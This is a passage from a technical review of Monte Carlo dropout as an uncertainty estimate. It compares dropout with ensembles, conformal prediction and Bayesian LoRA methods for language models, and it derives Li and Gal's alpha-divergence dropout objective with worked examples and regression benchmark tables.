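The test conditions were unfavourable to dropout. Zamyatin and colleagues fixed the rate at 0.1 and used four passes, to match the four ensemble members. They also trained the network without dropout and applied the masks only for prediction. The variational argument therefore doesn't apply, because it depends on the loss that dropout training minimises. The weights also never adapted to the masks, which may explain the half-point loss in accuracy. However, their results on ordinary and corrupted images closely match those of Ovadia and colleagues, so the ranking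 probably does not depend on these choices alone.

The benefit of dropout also depends on the network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) used 50 dropout passes on two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In GoogLeNet, with 6 million weights, dropout halved the ECE from 2.82% to 1.37%. In a version of VGG16 with 90 million weights, the ECE barely changed, from 5.66% to 5.61%. Accuracy fell slightly in both, from 89.7% to 88.7% and from 93.0% to 92.5%. The larger network, which was the more overconfident of the two, had fitted its training data almost perfectly, and its passes agreed even on ambiguous images such as shirts, which it often confused with T-shirts. The method section describes no search over dropout rates, and a higher rate might have made the passes disagree more.

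Ruijs and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but they compared dropout with conformal prediction, which needs only one pass through the network. Conformal prediction uses held-out images, 2,000 in this case, to set a threshold, then returns every label whose probability passes it. If new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the returned set contains the true label at a chosen rate, on average. Both networks reached the 95% target. The larger one returned a single label for 7,551 of the 8,000 test images, and GoogLeNet for 6,431. Dropout alone has no such guarantee, but a conformal threshold can be applied to its averaged probabilities.

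### Inputs far from the data

The August 2025 comparison *Calibrated and uncertain?* tested six methods on inputs much further from the training data than house-number images are. It used synthetic data whose true class probabilities are known. Each input was a point on a plane, with most training points within a radius of 30 of the centre, and the classes overlapped so much that the best possible accuracy was about 74%. The methods were MC dropout, two kinds of ensemble with 20 networks each, a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities, a Gaussian process, and a mixture model that also estimates where the inputs lie. The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points.

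All six were reasonably well calibrated near the data. At radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the ReLU networks mostly gave one class a probability near 1 with an uncertainty near zero, and the ensembles did no better than dropout. The Gaussian process stayed near one half with high uncertainty. Changing the dropout rate between 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 hardly mattered except in the smallest networks, which also fitted worse. Switching to tanh units capped the probabilities at around 0.8, but dropout's uncertainty still did not clearly rise away from the data.

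The softmax explains why this differs from the carbon dioxide example of Gal and Ghahramani, where the spread grew with distance. Far from the data, a network of rectified linear units is close to linear along any direction. Suppose the input to the softmax grows with radius $r$ as $gr$, where $g$ is 0.1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02 across passes. At $r=30$ the input is $3\pm0.6$, and a typical range of probabilities is 0.92 to 0.97. At $r=800$ the input is $80\pm16$. Its spread has grown more than 25-fold, but every pass gives a probability indistinguishable from 1. The average would stay away from 1 only if the sign of $g$ differed between passes, and small variations around one solution rarely change the sign.

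The data are two-dimensional, and the study warns against generalising from them. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on the spread of class probabilities alone to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Where ensembles fall short

Ensembles do not always outperform dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* compared the two on a network that predicts how a car's bumper beam deforms. The dropout rate was tuned, since the network learned it separately for each layer. Dropout's mean error was 4.50%, compared with 2.89% for an ensemble of ten networks. But the ensemble's intervals contained the true value less than half as often as they should have, while dropout's always contained it and were, if anything, too wide. Dropout also took a tenth of the training time. The study varied only two design parameters of a single component, and it suggests that the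 ensemble members might differ more if the designs varied more.

*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) also supports that explanation. It measured the rank correlation between predicted variance and actual error in networks that estimate the effect of a treatment. For dropout, the correlation was between about 0.21 and 0.45 in every setting. A five-member ensemble did better when the shift was strong enough to make its members disagree, but dropout was steadier when the members had all converged to similar answers. An ensemble has no spread if every network learns the same function, however wrong that function is, while dropout always has some because its masks keep injecting noise.

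This makes dropout useful for ranking predictions, but only modestly. A correlation of 0.21 to 0.45 is weaker than the 0.59 in the chest X-ray study, and in both cases many low-variance predictions still have large errors. A constant injection of noise is also not evidence that the noise is the right size. In the treatment study, the uncorrected dropout intervals had calibration errors of 0.10 and 0.13 and needed a conformal correction on held-out data.

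### Language models

Training several large language models just to estimate uncertainty is rarely practical, so most of this work concerns fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small update,

$$W=W_0+\tfrac{a}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and $a$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=9$, the update has about 74,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

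Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six question sets on common sense, science and reading. They compared plain LoRA with MC dropout, an average of checkpoints saved during one training run, temperature scaling, a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights using the curvature of the loss), and their own method, which learns a distribution over $A$ and $B$. The table averages their results over the six tasks.

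| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 75.9% | 18.0% | 1.42 |
| MC dropout | 75.6% | 17.3% | 1.31 |
| Checkpoint average | 75.7% | 15.2% | 1.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4% | 0.60 |
| Laplace approximation | 76.1% | 4.8% | 0.57 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 5.0% | 0.56 |

Dropout changed little, while temperature scaling, which fits one number on held-out data, did far more. The same was true under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues tuned the model on elementary science questions and tested it on computer science, engineering, law and health. Plain LoRA was right about 42% of the time, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 35.5%. Dropout lowered the ECE to 35.0%, temperature scaling to 18.2% and Bayesian-LoRA to 15.2%. On mathematics problems with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, dropout lowered the negative log-likelihood of the worked solutions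 from 2.17 to 2.10, while Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 0.51.

One likely reason is that dropout in LoRA usually acts only on the input to the adapter. All passes then share the term $W_0x$ and differ only in the small update, so their predictions are nearly the same. The comparison also used the same fixed hyperparameters for every method, so the dropout rate was not tuned separately. Tuning alone seems unlikely to close a gap of eleven points in ECE, but a rate chosen for calibration could have narrowed it. The main results include no scores for a deep ensemble of adapters.

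Newer methods randomise a different part of the adapter. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ matrices, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$. A random diagonal matrix $D$ placed between $B$ and $A$, as in $BDA$, can switch these matrices on and off, which is ordinary dropout applied to a layer of $r$ linear units. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) explains that an earlier method, DropLoRA, drops the matrices at a fixed rate in training, then turns dropout off and rescales the weights for prediction, so it gives a single answer with no spread. The 2026 method instead treats $D$ as an unknown with its own distribution and keeps it random at prediction time.

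*RewardUQ* (2026) gives dropout a fairer test, and the result is closer. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers and learn from pairs in which a person preferred one answer to the other. If a reward model is unsure about an answer, training can discount the score or ask a person for more labels. The study compared four methods on Qwen3 models, each of which produces a score and an interval around it:

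- dropout just before the output layer of a fully fine-tuned model
- an ensemble of LoRA adapters
- an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen model
- a Bayesian linear layer on top of a frozen model

The study tuned each method's hyperparameters, including the dropout rate, and ranked the methods by how often they were confidently right, with a penalty for being confidently wrong. The Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings, especially when the frozen model had already learned to judge answers. When the starting model was general-purpose, dropout and the LoRA ensemble did better than the methods that kept the model frozen. All four methods had similar calibration, with an ECE below 10%. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method.

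The test does not isolate the effect of the masks, because the dropout model also learned its scores differently from the others, through the probabilities it gave to whole answers. Its computational demands also limited the dropout and LoRA-ensemble experiments to models of up to 4 billion weights, which is small for 2026.

### The cost of repeated passes

Dropout's main advantage is that it needs only one training run. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the dropout network took 18 minutes to train and evaluate, against 15 for the single network and 75 for the ensemble, which also had four times as many weights to store. Lin and colleagues, however, list dropout's training time as four times that of plain LoRA, compared with three times for a three-member ensemble. Dropout training needs only one mask per example, so they presumably drew four in each training step too.

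Dropout can need more compute than an ensemble at prediction time. A four-member ensemble needs four passes per input, while dropout needs about 50 if the user follows the common advice. If training on one image takes as much compute as about three forward passes, training three extra networks for 75 rounds on 50,000 images takes as much as about 34 million forward passes. The ensemble saves 46 passes per prediction, so it makes up for the extra training after roughly 730,000 predictions. A heavily used model reaches that number soon, but a scientific study that makes a few thousand predictions never does. If dropout uses only four passes, it needs less total compute regardless of the number of predictions.

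When one processor lacks the memory to run the passes in parallel, several can share them. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) spread the random samples over several graphics processors. Training scaled almost perfectly when they added processors in proportion to the samples. For a fixed amount of work, the usual approach of splitting the data between processors was faster.

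MC dropout makes most sense for a network that was already trained with dropout and is impractical to retrain, when the aim is to rank a limited number of predictions for checking. Even then, some alternatives run faster. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared it on embedded processors with deep ensembles and with repulsive last-layer ensembles, which add several output layers to one pretrained network and train them to make different predictions. The last-layer ensembles were the fastest of the methods tested because the shared part of the network runs only once per input. However, they need some further training, whereas dropout needs none.

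## How is dropout trained with an alpha-divergence?

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal try to get a wider spread by changing the training objective of a single dropout network, whereas ensembles train more networks. They argue that minimising $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ makes the approximate posterior $q$ too narrow, so they minimise another alpha-divergence instead. The masks and the keep probability stay the same, so the new objective can only change which weight matrix $M$ training finds.

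### Why minimising KL[q||p] narrows q

$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ averages $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, so it becomes very large if $q$ puts much probability where the posterior $p$ has almost none. Regions where the posterior has probability and $q$ has none contribute nothing to the average, so the penalty for missing part of the posterior is small. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls this behaviour zero-forcing, because $q$ has to be zero wherever $p$ is. If $p$ consists of 100 identical Gaussians in a row that merge into a plateau, the single Gaussian that minimizes the divergence is only as wide as one of them.

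Correlated weights have a similar effect. Suppose the posterior over two weights is a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and suppose $q$ has to treat the weights as independent, each with variance $v$. Up to constants,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\frac{v}{0.19}-\log v,\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\frac1v+\log v,$$

where $0.19=1-0.9^2$. The minimum is at $v=0.19$ for $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ and at $v=1$ for $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$. The posterior is a long, thin ridge along the diagonal, and an independent Gaussian cannot tilt to follow it. Under $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$ it shrinks until it fits inside the ridge, and under $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$ it grows until it covers the ridge's whole length.

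The value 0.19 is the variance one weight would have if we knew the other exactly. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the rule for Gaussian posteriors over any number of weights. The best independent Gaussian matches the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix under $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$, and the diagonal of the covariance matrix under $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$.

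### A family between the two KL divergences

The alpha-divergence connects these two extremes:

$$D_\alpha[p\,\|\,q]=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\int p(W)^\alpha\,q(W)^{1-\alpha}\,dW\right).$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the integral measures overlap. It equals 1 when the two distributions agree and is smaller otherwise. Three values matter most here:

- **Alpha near 0** gives $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$. We can write $p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha}$ as $q\,e^{\alpha\log(p/q)}$, which is approximately $q\,(1+\alpha\log(p/q))$. The integral is then about $1-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]$, and dividing by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ leaves the KL divergence.
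- **Alpha equal to 0.5** gives $2\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2\,dW$, which is four times the squared Hellinger distance. It is the only member of the family that treats $p$ and $q$ symmetrically.
- **Alpha near 1** gives $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$, because swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula turns $\alpha$ into $1-\alpha$.

The posterior with two equal, well-separated humps shows what changes along the way. If $q$ covers only one hump, the integral is $2^{-\alpha}$ and the divergence is

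$$D_\alpha[p\,\|\,q]=\frac{1-2^{-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The penalty for leaving out half of the posterior is 0.69 when $\alpha$ is near 0, 1.17 at 0.5 and 5.2 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

In the example with two correlated weights, Margossian and colleagues' condition for the best $q$ reduces to $\alpha v^2+(1-2\alpha)v=0.19(1-\alpha)$. The table gives its solutions, along with the variances of the sum and difference of the two weights. The sum and difference are the outputs of a linear model at the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

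| Alpha | Variance of each weight | Variance of $w_1+w_2$ | Variance of $w_1-w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact posterior | 1 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Margossian and colleagues prove that the variances rise with alpha in this way for every Gaussian posterior with correlated weights. They also prove that an independent $q$ can match at most one of three quantities: the variances, the diagonal of the inverse covariance, and the determinant of the covariance, which measures overall volume. In this example, $\alpha=0.5$ matches the determinant, but the predictions are wrong at every alpha. Near $\alpha=0$, the variance of $w_1+w_2$ is ten times too small, and at $\alpha=1$ the variance of $w_1-w_2$ is ten times too large. A wider $q$ therefore gives safer error bars for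 some inputs but needlessly wide ones for others.

Minka makes the same point with two binary variables that always take the same value, 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾. The best independent $q$ at $\alpha=1$ matches each variable's own probabilities, but it puts ⅜ of its probability on impossible combinations, where the two differ. For any $\alpha$ up to ½, the best $q$ avoids these combinations by putting all its probability on both variables being 1. Minka concludes that neither $q$ is better in general, because the choice depends on which property of $p$ the user needs.

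Unlike in these examples, training with dropout cannot set the variances of $q$ freely. A weight with trained value $m$ has variance $p(1-p)m^2$, where $p$ is the keep probability, so with $p$ fixed, $q$ can widen only if the weights grow in magnitude.

Papers number the family differently. Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, minimise Rényi's divergence from $q$ to the posterior,

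$$\frac{1}{a-1}\log\int q(W)^a\,p(W)^{1-a}\,dW,$$

whose order $a$ equals $1-\alpha$ on the scale used here. The two formulas have the same best $q$, since one is an increasing function of the other. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) and *Alpha-Divergences in Variational Dropout* also put the ordinary KL divergence at 1. An older scale, due to Amari, runs from −1 to 1.

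| Best $q$ under | Scale used here | Li and Turner's order | Amari's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\Vert\,p]$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\Vert\,q]$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Alpha = 1" can therefore mean ordinary variational inference in one paper and its opposite in another.

### Power expectation propagation and black-box alpha

With prior $p_0(W)$ and likelihood $f_n(W)=p(y_n\mid x_n,W)$ for data point $n$, the posterior is proportional to $p_0\prod_n f_n$. In the ordinary variational objective, the log turns this product into a sum, which a random batch of examples can estimate without bias. An alpha-divergence between $q$ and the whole posterior keeps the product inside an average over $q$, so a batch cannot replace the full dataset as easily.

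Expectation propagation, an earlier method of Minka's, avoids the product by treating one data point at a time. It replaces each $f_n$ with a simpler function $\tilde f_n$, usually of Gaussian shape and known as a site, and takes $q$ to be proportional to $p_0\prod_n\tilde f_n$. Power expectation propagation (power EP) repeats four steps for each data point:

1. Divide $q$ by $\tilde f_n^{\,\alpha}$. The result is the cavity distribution, which is $q$ with part of that data point's influence removed.
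2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the true likelihood raised to the same power, $f_n^\alpha$.
3. Adjust $q$ until its mean and variance match those of the product.
4. Update $\tilde f_n$ so that the prior times all the sites again equals $q$.

When the power EP steps converge, $q$ minimises the alpha-divergence from each of $N$ distributions, where the $n$-th is $q$ with $f_n$ in place of $\tilde f_n$. This criterion is local, so running power EP at $\alpha=1$ does not minimise $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$ for the posterior as a whole. Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, consider the local criterion safer when the posterior has many modes, because minimising the global divergence can give a $q$ that covers all the modes and puts much of its probability in the empty space between them.

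Minka originally introduced the powers in *Power EP* to make integrals easier, not to deal with uncertainty. For example, averaging $1/(x^2+1)$ over a Gaussian is awkward, but raising it to the power −1 gives $x^2+1$, which is simple to average.

Power EP has to store a separate site for every data point. With 50,000 images and a million weights, each with its own mean and variance, that would take $10^{11}$ numbers. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues solved this by using one site for all the data points, so that $\tilde f=(q/p_0)^{1/N}$ up to a constant. Power EP has an energy function whose stationary points are its solutions, and with a shared site it becomes the black-box alpha objective:

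$$L_\alpha(q)=-\frac1\alpha\sum_{n=1}^N\log\mathbb E_q\left[\left(\frac{f_n(W)\,p_0(W)^{1/N}}{q(W)^{1/N}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The fraction compares the likelihood of one data point with the average site. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the log and the power cancel, and $L_\alpha$ becomes $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_0]-\sum_n\mathbb E_q[\log f_n]$, the ordinary variational objective with its sign flipped. For other values of $\alpha$, gradient descent on random batches can minimise $L_\alpha$ directly, without the message passing of power EP. Sharing the site changes the problem, but Hernández-Lobato and colleagues expect the difference to fade as the dataset grows and each data point matters less. Li and Gal call the sharing ad hoc because it gives up some of power EP's guarantees.

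Li and Turner derived the same objective by starting from the divergence for the whole posterior and treating every data point as if it had the same likelihood as the one in the current batch. The objective therefore approximates both the local and the global criterion.

Hernández-Lobato and colleagues estimated the expectation by drawing $K$ sets of weights from $q$ and evaluating the likelihood, the prior and $q$ at each. This is practical for the independent Gaussians they used, since the whole batch can share the same $K$ sets. But dropout draws new masks for every example, so a batch of 100 examples with 10 passes each involves 1,000 sets of weights. For a network with a million weights, that is a billion numbers. Ordinary dropout training never builds these sets, because it masks the units instead and its KL term depends only on $M$.

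The original derivation also assumes that $q$ belongs to the exponential family, which includes Gaussians but not dropout's mixture of two narrow Gaussians. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) lists this assumption as the method's main limitation. For plain 0-or-1 masks, the mask and the lengths of the columns of $M$ almost completely determine both densities, so specialised code could probably avoid the storage. But each kind of layer would need its own implementation, and Li and Gal wanted a method that changes only the loss.

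### The dropout objective

Li and Gal removed the density of $q$ from the expectation by changing variables. *Soft Specialists* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes the result as a way to scale alpha-divergence inference to deep networks. The new variable is the cavity distribution for the shared site, which is $q$ divided by $\tilde f^{\,\alpha}$ and rescaled:

$$\tilde q(W)\propto q(W)^{1-\alpha/N}\,p_0(W)^{\alpha/N}.$$

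Solving for $q$ gives

$$q(W)=\frac1Z\,\tilde q(W)\left(\frac{\tilde q(W)}{p_0(W)}\right)^{\alpha/(N-\alpha)},$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. The expectation in black-box alpha then simplifies, because the powers of $q$ and $p_0$ combine into $\tilde q$:

$$\mathbb E_q\left[\left(\frac{f_n\,p_0^{1/N}}{q^{1/N}}\right)^\alpha\right]=\int q^{1-\alpha/N}\,p_0^{\alpha/N}f_n^\alpha\,dW=Z^{-(1-\alpha/N)}\;\mathbb E_{\tilde q}\left[f_n^\alpha\right].$$

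Taking logs, summing over the $N$ data points and multiplying by $-1/\alpha$ gives

$$L_\alpha=\frac{N-\alpha}{\alpha}\log Z-\frac1\alpha\sum_{n=1}^N\log\mathbb E_{\tilde q}\left[f_n^\alpha\right].$$

The term with $Z$ turns out to be a Rényi divergence. Let $\beta=N/(N-\alpha)$, so that $\beta-1=\alpha/(N-\alpha)$. Then

$$\frac{N-\alpha}{\alpha}\log Z=\frac{1}{\beta-1}\log\int\tilde q(W)^\beta\,p_0(W)^{1-\beta}\,dW=R_\beta[\tilde q\,\|\,p_0].$$

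Every step so far is exact, given a finite $Z$. The approximation comes from letting $\alpha/N$ go to 0. The order $\beta$ then goes to 1, where the Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence, and $\tilde q$ becomes the same as $q$. With 1,000 data points and $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, $\beta$ is 1.0005. The result is

$$\tilde L_\alpha(q)=\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p_0]-\frac1\alpha\sum_{n=1}^N\log\mathbb E_q\left[f_n(W)^\alpha\right].$$

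Despite the name of the method, the divergence from the prior is now an ordinary KL divergence. Alpha appears only in the data term.

For dropout, we can calculate how much the approximation matters. In this example, $\tilde q$ is the dropout distribution, a column of $M$ has length 1, the keep probability is 0.9 and the prior length-scale is 1. With $\alpha=1$ and 1,000 data points, the matching $q$ keeps the column with probability 0.9002 instead of 0.9. The weight decay factor from the exact Rényi term is also 0.9002 instead of 0.9, so both parts of the approximation have little effect. With only 10 data points the figure would be 0.924, and with one data point and $\alpha=1$ the derivation breaks down because $N-\alpha$ is zero.

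### The training step

The KL term is the same as in ordinary dropout, so it again becomes weight decay, $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. The data term needs several passes per example. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that pass $k$ gives to the correct class. The loss for one example in classification is

$$-\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k^{\,\alpha}\right).$$

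For regression with a single output $y$, predictions $\hat y_k$ and noise precision $\tau$, it is

$$-\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha\tau}{2}(y-\hat y_k)^2\right)\right)-\frac12\log\tau.$$

One step of training works as follows:

1. Take a random batch and make $K$ copies of each example.
2. Run the network with a fresh mask for every copy.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the correct answer on each pass and multiply it by $\alpha$.
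4. For each example, exponentiate the $K$ values, average them, take the log and divide by $-\alpha$.
5. Average over the batch, add $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2N}\|M\|^2$, and update $M$ by gradient descent.

The averaging in step 4 must be done separately for each example, inside the log, and with the log-sum-exp trick. Li and Gal's classification code adds a loss function and a helper that runs the layers $K$ times, but leaves the layers unchanged. Prediction uses ordinary MC dropout, which averages the class probabilities without raising them to a power.

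Li and Gal describe the classification loss as standard cross-entropy applied to averaged powers of the probabilities. This is mathematically correct, but implementing it with a library function that rescales its inputs to sum to 1 is risky. At $\alpha=0.5$, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.32, and rescaling them would change the loss. Because of a misprint, their regression formula adds the $\log\tau$ term instead of subtracting it. Training $\tau$ with that sign could lower the loss indefinitely by shrinking $\tau$ toward zero.

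In ordinary dropout, the user can calculate the noise precision $\tau$ from the weight decay after training. With an alpha-divergence, $\tau$ multiplies $\alpha$ inside the exponential, so doubling either one changes the relative influence of the passes in the same way. The user therefore has to choose or learn $\tau$ during training.

The main drawback is that training needs $K$ forward and backward passes per example, plus the memory to hold them. Li and Gal used $K=10$ in most of their tests. Li and Turner point out that, because the gradient is a weighted average over the $K$ passes, we can pick one pass at random, with probability equal to its weight, and backpropagate through that one alone. The gradient stays correct on average but becomes noisier.

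### One data point, three passes

The weights in that average show what alpha does. Differentiating the classification loss gives

$$-\sum_{k=1}^K g_k\,\nabla\log\pi_k,\qquad g_k=\frac{\pi_k^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_j\pi_j^{\,\alpha}}.$$

Suppose three passes give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Alpha | Loss | Weight on the 0.9 pass | Weight on the 0.5 pass | Weight on the 0.1 pass |
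|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The loss is minus the log of an average of the three probabilities, and alpha determines the kind of average. When alpha is near 0, it is the geometric mean, 0.36, which one pass with a low probability can lower a lot. When alpha is 1, it is the ordinary mean, 0.5. If all three passes had given 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 at every alpha. The disagreement between the passes therefore adds 0.34 to the loss when alpha is near 0, 0.15 when alpha is 0.5, and nothing when alpha is 1.

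For each pass, the gradient on the softmax input of the correct class is $g_k(1-\pi_k)$, where the factor $1-\pi_k$ shrinks as the pass becomes more confident in that class. With alpha near 0, the gradients for the three passes are 0.03, 0.17 and 0.30, so the worst pass has nine times as much influence as the best. With alpha at 1, they are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.06. Ordinary dropout training gives the largest gradients to the masks that get an example wrong, which pulls all the masks towards the same answer. With a larger alpha, a mask that fails on an example has little influence as long as other masks handle that example well.

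Regression behaves the same way. The five passes in the earlier example returned 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6. If $\tau=4.5$ and the true value is 3.0, the loss without the $\log\tau$ term is 1.62 when alpha is near 0, 1.38 at 0.5 and 1.19 at 1. The weight on the closest pass, 2.6, rises from 0.20 to 0.33 and then 0.46, while the weight on the furthest, 1.8, falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and then 0.03. If all five passes had returned their mean, 2.2, the loss would have been 1.44 at every alpha. The spread among these passes therefore raises the loss when alpha is near 0 but lowers it at 0.5 and 1.

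Spread does not always help, however. If the mean prediction misses by $e$ and the passes have a small variance $v$ around it, expanding the loss gives

$$\frac{\tau e^2}{2}+\frac{\tau v}{2}\left(1-\alpha\tau e^2\right).$$

With alpha near 0, the term in $v$ is always positive, so spread at a training point always raises the loss. With a positive alpha, the term becomes negative once $e^2$ exceeds $1/(\alpha\tau)$. This happens when the error is more than one standard deviation of the noise at $\alpha=1$, or more than about 1.4 standard deviations at $\alpha=0.5$. Spread therefore lowers the loss at training points that the average prediction fits badly, but still raises it at points that the average fits well.

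For a given set of passes, the loss never increases as alpha rises, by a theorem on averages of powers in Minka's report. A lower training loss at $\alpha=1$ than at $\alpha=0.5$ is therefore not evidence of a better model.

With one pass per example, the sum has a single term and alpha cancels:

$$-\frac1\alpha\log\pi_1^{\,\alpha}=-\log\pi_1.$$

With one pass ($K=1$), the loss is the ordinary dropout loss, whatever the value of alpha. With a few passes, it falls between that loss and its large-$K$ limit. For example, if the masks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 equally often and $\alpha=1$, the loss averages 1.03 with one pass and 0.85 with two, and approaches 0.69 as $K$ grows. Standard training code draws one mask per example, so adding alpha to the loss without changing the rest of the code still trains with ordinary dropout.

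## What happens to fit and predictive spread as alpha rises?

With a larger alpha, a mask that does badly on an example adds little to the loss as long as other masks do well. We therefore expect the average prediction to get slightly worse and the predictive distribution as a whole to get better. This often happens in regression, although on many datasets almost nothing changes. In classification the results are mixed.

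### Ten regression datasets

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal trained networks at alpha 0 (ordinary variational dropout), 0.5 and 1 on the ten regression datasets that Gal and Ghahramani had used to test MC dropout. Each network had one hidden layer of 50 rectified linear units (100 for the two largest datasets), and training used $K=10$ passes per example. The table gives negative log-likelihood (NLL) and RMSE for eight of the datasets, and lower is better for both. It also includes results for a Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

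| Dataset | NLL: 0 | NLL: 0.5 | NLL: 1 | NLL: HMC | RMSE: 0 | RMSE: 0.5 | RMSE: 1 | RMSE: HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Yacht | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Concrete | 2.98 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 2.72 | 4.92 | 4.62 | 4.76 | 4.12 |
| Kin8nm | −0.83 | −1.03 | −1.10 | −1.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
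| Boston housing | 2.42 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.85 | 2.97 | 3.04 | 2.76 |
| Power | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.76 | 2.70 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.73 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 3.91 |
| Red wine | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The trade-off is clearest on Energy. Raising alpha from 0 to 0.5 lowers the NLL by 1.01, so the typical probability density at the true value rises by a factor of about 2.7, but the RMSE gets 9% worse. The pattern is the same on Yacht, with a smaller gain. On Concrete both scores improve, and on Kin8nm the NLL keeps falling up to alpha 1 with no loss of fit. The scores barely change on Power, Protein and Red wine, and the differences on Boston housing are about the size of their standard errors.

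On Year, the largest dataset, the RMSE rises from 8.66 to 8.80 to 8.97 as alpha rises, and the NLL is 3.59, 3.54 and 3.59. The paper prints the last NLL with a minus sign, which is almost certainly a mistake. On Naval Propulsion the NLL is −2.80 at every alpha, against −7.31 for HMC. The identical scores suggest that something other than alpha limited them, perhaps a lower bound on the noise variance.

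Alpha 0.5 has a lower NLL than alpha 0 on seven of the ten datasets and ties on the other three. Its RMSE is lower on two, higher on five and tied on three. HMC has a lower RMSE than any of the dropout networks on eight of the nine datasets where Li and Gal give its scores, and a lower NLL on seven. On the other two, Energy and Yacht, dropout at alpha 0.5 has the lower NLL despite a much larger RMSE.

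Some of the gain over ordinary dropout comes from a weak baseline. Mukhoti and colleagues later trained ordinary dropout networks for longer and tuned the noise precision and dropout rate, reaching an NLL of 1.21 on Energy, 1.25 on Yacht and 2.93 on Concrete. This shrinks the advantage of alpha 0.5 from 1.01 to 0.47 on Energy, from 0.30 to 0.17 on Yacht and from 0.10 to 0.05 on Concrete. The tuned network's RMSE on Energy was also half that of the alpha-divergence network. The alpha-divergence networks didn't get the same tuning, though, so the new comparison somewhat favors ordinary dropout.

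### What the log-likelihood can show about spread

Li and Gal's regression tables contain no predictive variances or intervals, so we have to infer the spread from the NLL. Suppose every prediction is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\log s+\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{2s^2}.$$

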